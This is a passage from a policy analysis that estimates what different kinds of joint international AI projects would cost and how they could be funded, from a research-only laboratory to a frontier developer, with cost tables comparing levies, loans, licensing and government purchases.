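Part of the Centre's case for a large project already assumes that the project will sell. In a market where the best model wins most customers, a slightly worse one may earn almost nothing. That risk matters much less to a laboratory that gives its research away.

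The Centre also has reasons for scale that don't depend on customers. Most approaches to AI work better with more compute, good researchers want to work where there is plenty of it, and the Centre wants to run 3 to 10 research programmes at once. These reasons support building a large cluster, but not one that grows as fast as OpenAI's, because the Centre advises Europe against trying to beat American companies at their own methods.

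If members restrict rival training, the project may need surprisingly little money. Forethought's draft treaty would bar members from training a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP unless the project approved. By Berg and Ho's method, hardware for a run of that size would cost about $2 billion a year for three years. A project with the low budget of $12 billion a year could train a model with six times the compute the treaty would allow anyone else.

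The limit would have to come down over time, because better methods let developers do more with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given result fell to a third each year, a company that kept to the limit could after two years train a model that would take 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP today, more than the project's own first run. Forethought would let the project change the limit for this reason. Countries that stay outside the treaty are a harder problem. Forethought would exclude them from trade in AI, but if one of them kept training larger models anyway, the project would have to keep up with it.

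Forethought wants training runs 3 or 10 times the usual size, and their cost depends on whether the experiments have to grow too. The middle budget is $30 billion a year, of which $26 billion is research compute, and the final run is assumed to use a tenth of that compute.

| | Run 3 times larger | Run 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final run grows | $35bn | $53bn |
| All research compute grows | $82bn | $264bn |

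The real cost would probably be in between, since researchers would want to test a design at larger sizes before risking such an expensive run on it. A ban and a lead are also partly substitutes, so the project needs to spend less on staying ahead when more countries respect the ban.

### What a research-only laboratory costs

LawZero (2026), a non-profit laboratory in Montréal founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, announced in September that Canada and Germany would give it up to C$300 million (about US$215 million). The laboratory is a good example of what joint public money can buy, although it is not strictly a joint project because an independent board governs it. It is developing "Scientist AI", a system meant to give evidence-based answers without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero expects the system to also provide guardrails for companies' models.

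The two governments agreed on this fairly quickly. In February, seven months before the funding announcement, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* reports that LawZero had previously raised just over US$35 million, so the governments' offer is about six times that amount.

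LawZero's announcement does not give the number of years or each country's share. Spread over three years, the full amount would be about US$72 million a year, or 0.24% of the middle AI budget. If LawZero spent half of the money on a cluster at the Centre's 2024 prices, it could buy around 760 superchips. In a 100-day run at 40% of their theoretical speed, these would perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, two thirds of the compute used for GPT-4. That much compute is far below the 2026 frontier but enough to test a new training method on a fairly capable model.

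According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, LawZero chose to be a non-profit so that it would be "insulated from market and government pressures". Public funding helps insulate it from the market, but two governments will now provide most of its money, and both expect benefits at home. LawZero is opening an office in Berlin and putting its computing infrastructure in Canada.

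A research-only laboratory could be several times larger than this and still be cheap. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* says that the AI industry spends only about 2% of its R&D budget on safety research. At that rate, a company with Anthropic's $26 billion of research compute would spend about $0.5 billion a year on safety. States could match that amount for less than a third of CERN's budget, though Anthropic may well spend a larger share on safety than the industry average.

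The need for scale could return if the research succeeded. The Centre expects that turning the most promising approach into a competitive model will take a great deal of compute. LawZero could then look for a much larger funder, or publish its method and hope that companies adopt it. Publishing costs almost nothing, but companies would adopt a safer method more readily if it were also as capable and as cheap as their own.

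### What a project saves by staying behind

Many projects could do useful work with a model that is a year old by the standards of the frontier. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor *f* each year, a developer that reaches it *n* months after the leader pays

cost = (leader's cost) / *f*<sup>*n*/12</sup>

With *f* = 3 and a lag of 12 months, the follower pays a third of what the leader paid.

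Estimates of *f* differ widely. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in predicting text had halved about every eight months. That makes *f* about 2.8, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that improvements in methods were worth about a factor of 4 a year. In December 2025 the AI governance researcher Aaron Scher published an analysis titled *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

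These estimates partly measure different things. An estimate of how cheaply later models catch up with earlier ones includes the benefit of better training data, some of which comes from the earlier models. Prices can also suggest a high *f*. The Centre notes that GPT-4o mini was about as good as the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 16 months earlier, and 100 to 200 times cheaper to use. The price therefore fell by a factor of 32 to 53 a year. But this is the price of inference, which can be low even when the model was expensive to train.

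A small laboratory may also gain less than a large one from advances in training efficiency. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the improvement since 2012 depends on scale, and that small models have improved far more slowly.

The likely lag is easier to estimate. In late 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about a year behind the best closed ones. By October 2025 it estimated the gap at about three months on average. In January 2026 it found that Chinese models, many of them open, had been about seven months behind American models on average since 2023. The table shows what a follower would pay at each of these lags to match a model that cost the leader $10 billion.

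| | 3 months behind | 7 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 3 | $7.6bn | $5.3bn | $3.3bn |
| *f* = 4 | $7.1bn | $4.5bn | $2.5bn |
| *f* = 60 | $3.6bn | $0.9bn | $0.2bn |

At the lower two estimates, a lag of three months saves less than a third of the cost. A very large saving would require a lag of a year, unless the highest estimate is right.

The saving is larger when the leader's spending is growing, because last year's frontier cost less to reach. If a leader spends $26 billion a year on research compute and has tripled its spending in a year, the research behind last year's models cost about $8.7 billion. A follower could repeat it for $2.9 billion with *f* = 3. With 3,000 staff at the Centre's rate, the project would cost just under $5 billion a year. This assumes that experiments get cheaper as quickly as final runs, which nobody has really shown.

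However, the follower gets this saving only once. If it stays a year behind, its costs still grow as fast as the leader's. When costs double every year and *f* is 3, a follower 12 months behind reaches any spending limit about 2.6 years later than the leader. Staying behind therefore weakens the claim that costs must outgrow contributions, but disproves it only if the leaders' spending slows down or members let the lag get longer.

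### Why followers need someone to follow

A follower spends less partly because the leader has already paid to find out what works. Suppose a leader tries ten designs at 1 unit each, finds one that works, and spends 3 units on the final run, for a total of 13. A follower that knows which design works can test it once and train its own model for a total of 4 units. If the leader keeps the design secret, the follower may have to try all ten itself.

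Followers can learn from published papers, from employees who change jobs, and from the leaders' models. They can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Sometimes a cheap model is possible only because an expensive one came first. The Centre points out that OpenAI had to scale up before it could make a model as efficient as GPT-4o mini.

DeepSeek is less of an exception than it seems. The widely quoted $5.6 million covered the final training run of one model and left out the earlier research. The Centre for Future Generations says DeepSeek still needed infrastructure worth billions of dollars. A project that set its budget at $5.6 million would have far too little money.

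Leaders can make following harder by hiding a model's reasoning, forbidding customers to train on its answers, or keeping their best models for internal use. But a company that sells to the public has to reveal something about its models, so followers benefit from the leaders' need for customers.

This limits what we can conclude from the low cost of following. State contributions could fund a joint project that stayed a year behind, but customers of OpenAI or Anthropic would still be paying for many of the discoveries it used. If governments closed those companies down, as MAGIC would largely do, the project would have to pay for its own exploration, though it could explore more slowly because nobody would be ahead. A follower also has no control over how quickly the leaders release their models. Being a year behind would defeat the purpose for governments that want a joint project mainly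 to control the most dangerous systems.

### Levies, loans, donated computing and government purchases

If contributions were too small, members could tax private developers. Levies have funded treaty bodies before. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay into international funds that compensate the victims of tanker spills. For AI, it might be simplest to tax spending on chips. Berg and Ho estimate that American companies spend about $244 billion a year on AI hardware. A 5% levy on that amount would raise about $12 billion a year, and a 12% levy about $29 billion.

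Such a levy has the advantage of growing with the cost of frontier AI, unlike ordinary contributions. If the largest developer accounts for a fifth of all taxed spending, a 20% levy gives the project as much as that developer spends, however fast spending grows. But companies would lobby hard against a levy that high, and some might build elsewhere.

Most of the companies are American, so the levy would need American consent. Other countries could tax the companies' local sales instead, but Canada dropped such a tax on digital services in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A levy also would not suit a project with a monopoly, because few rivals would be left to tax.

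A levy would not push the project to release its own models, but it would give member governments a financial interest in the growth of private AI, since any slowdown in the companies' spending would reduce the project's budget. That could make those governments reluctant to order a slowdown if one became necessary.

Borrowing creates pressure to sell only if the project has to repay the loan itself. Belfield notes that states borrowed heavily for the world wars, and less heavily for the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, while American governments refused to borrow trillions for clean energy. He thinks they will see AI as a long-term challenge like climate change, and will prefer to use a limited amount of public money to attract private money. Companies would want a profit, so the project would again face pressure to sell.

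If members repaid the loan from taxes, the yearly cost would look small at first. Borrowing the Centre's €31.5 billion over 30 years at 3% interest would cost €1.6 billion a year. But if members borrowed the same amount every three years to replace the chips, they would eventually be repaying ten loans at once, at €16 billion a year. Paying as they went would cost an average of €10.5 billion a year. Long loans make sense for buildings and power lines, which last for decades, but are a poor way to pay for chips.

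Donated computing time creates no pressure to deploy, though it comes in small amounts. The UK-led Alignment Project, which the Government of Canada (2025) joined, offers researchers dedicated computing as well as grants of up to C$1.8 million. On a larger scale, the Centre for Future Generations proposes that the EU's RAISE programme become the main user of the public share of Europe's AI factories and gigafactories. If the public share of the gigafactories is a third, that would be about 73,000 of the 220,000 chips they seem likely to start with.

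Those 73,000 chips would be at seven sites. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when the computers were in different places. With that slowdown, the chips would do the work of 32,000 to 43,000 in one place. Newer methods have probably reduced the slowdown, but even without it RAISE would have less than a fifth of the 400,000 chips in the Centre's plan.

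Member governments could also buy the project's services. If they paid $25 a month for each of 50 million public employees, the project would take in $15 billion a year. If half of that went on inference, $7.5 billion would be left for research, a quarter of the middle AI budget. Ministries might find it easier to justify a service their staff use than a contribution to research.

How much pressure these purchases create depends on the contract. If governments paid a fixed yearly fee for whatever model was current, the project would lose nothing by delaying a release, as long as its customers did not leave for a better product. If they paid on delivery of a new model, each month of delay would cost the project money. They could reduce this pressure by paying only for a model that passed agreed safety tests. Donors did something similar in 2009 when they promised $1.5 billion for pneumococcal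 vaccines that met set standards. Such a condition would give the project a reason to take safety seriously, but also a reason to argue for easier tests.

A large levy could fill the gap instead of sales, and so could member governments acting as very generous customers, but neither looks likely at $80 billion a year. At $5 billion, a modest levy or a few large government contracts could help considerably.

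### Selling by choice

A project whose members already cover its costs might still want to sell, because taxpayers would get some of their money back. The Centre for Future Generations wants a system of shares that favours smaller countries while giving larger ones a reason to invest more. States would have more reason to join if membership brought income, or at least access to a good model at a fair price.

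Sales would also put the models to wider use. The Centre worries that Europe could face steep price rises, or lose access altogether, if it relied on foreign AI. A model that stayed in the laboratory would not protect against either. But the project could make its models widely available without making a profit. If it charged only what inference costs, there would be no surplus for the next model to depend on.

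If members do want income, they can limit how much the project relies on it. Belfield suggests that the project could license the weights to a company or public agency in each member country, and these licensees could pay a fixed yearly fee. Keeping the weights in more places would give thieves more chances to steal them, and someone would have to check that licensees did not copy the weights or train them to do dangerous things.

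How the project uses licence fees matters more than how large they are. Suppose research costs $12 billion a year and licences bring in $2 billion. If members contribute the full $12 billion and receive the licence income as a refund a year later, a six-month gap in licensing costs them $1 billion in refunds but doesn't affect the next model's budget. If they contribute only $10 billion and rely on licences for the rest, the same gap cuts the research budget by $1 billion, or 8%.

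This seems a good answer to the fear that any sales would make a project depend on revenue. But members could change the rule in a tight year to keep their contributions down, and finance ministries would still prefer an early release to a late one. Limited licensing would also add little to the budget of a project that aims to match the leaders, since $2 billion is only 2.5% of $80 billion.

The table lists the main types of project. Its cost estimates are rough and rely on the assumptions above, including growth in leaders' spending that may not last.

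| Type of project | Scale it needs | Yearly cost | Feasible funding | Revenue dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research-only laboratory | Enough to test new methods on mid-sized models | $0.05–0.5bn | Contributions, donations, donated computing | None |
| Follower a year behind | About a ninth of a leader's research compute | $5bn, growing as fast as the leaders' costs | Contributions, perhaps with a levy or government contracts | Low at first, but it relies on discoveries by companies that sell |
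| Sole developer under a widely respected ban | Enough to stay well above the training limit | $12bn or less | Contributions, with licensing if members want it | Low while the ban holds |
| Frontier developer among rivals | Equal to the largest company | $30bn in late 2026, perhaps $80bn in late 2027 | Contributions for a few years, then sales, investors or a large levy | High once costs pass what members will pay |
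| Frontier developer with a clear lead | Runs 3 to 10 times larger than its rivals' | $35–264bn | Contributions on a wartime scale, or sales and investors | Very high without an emergency |
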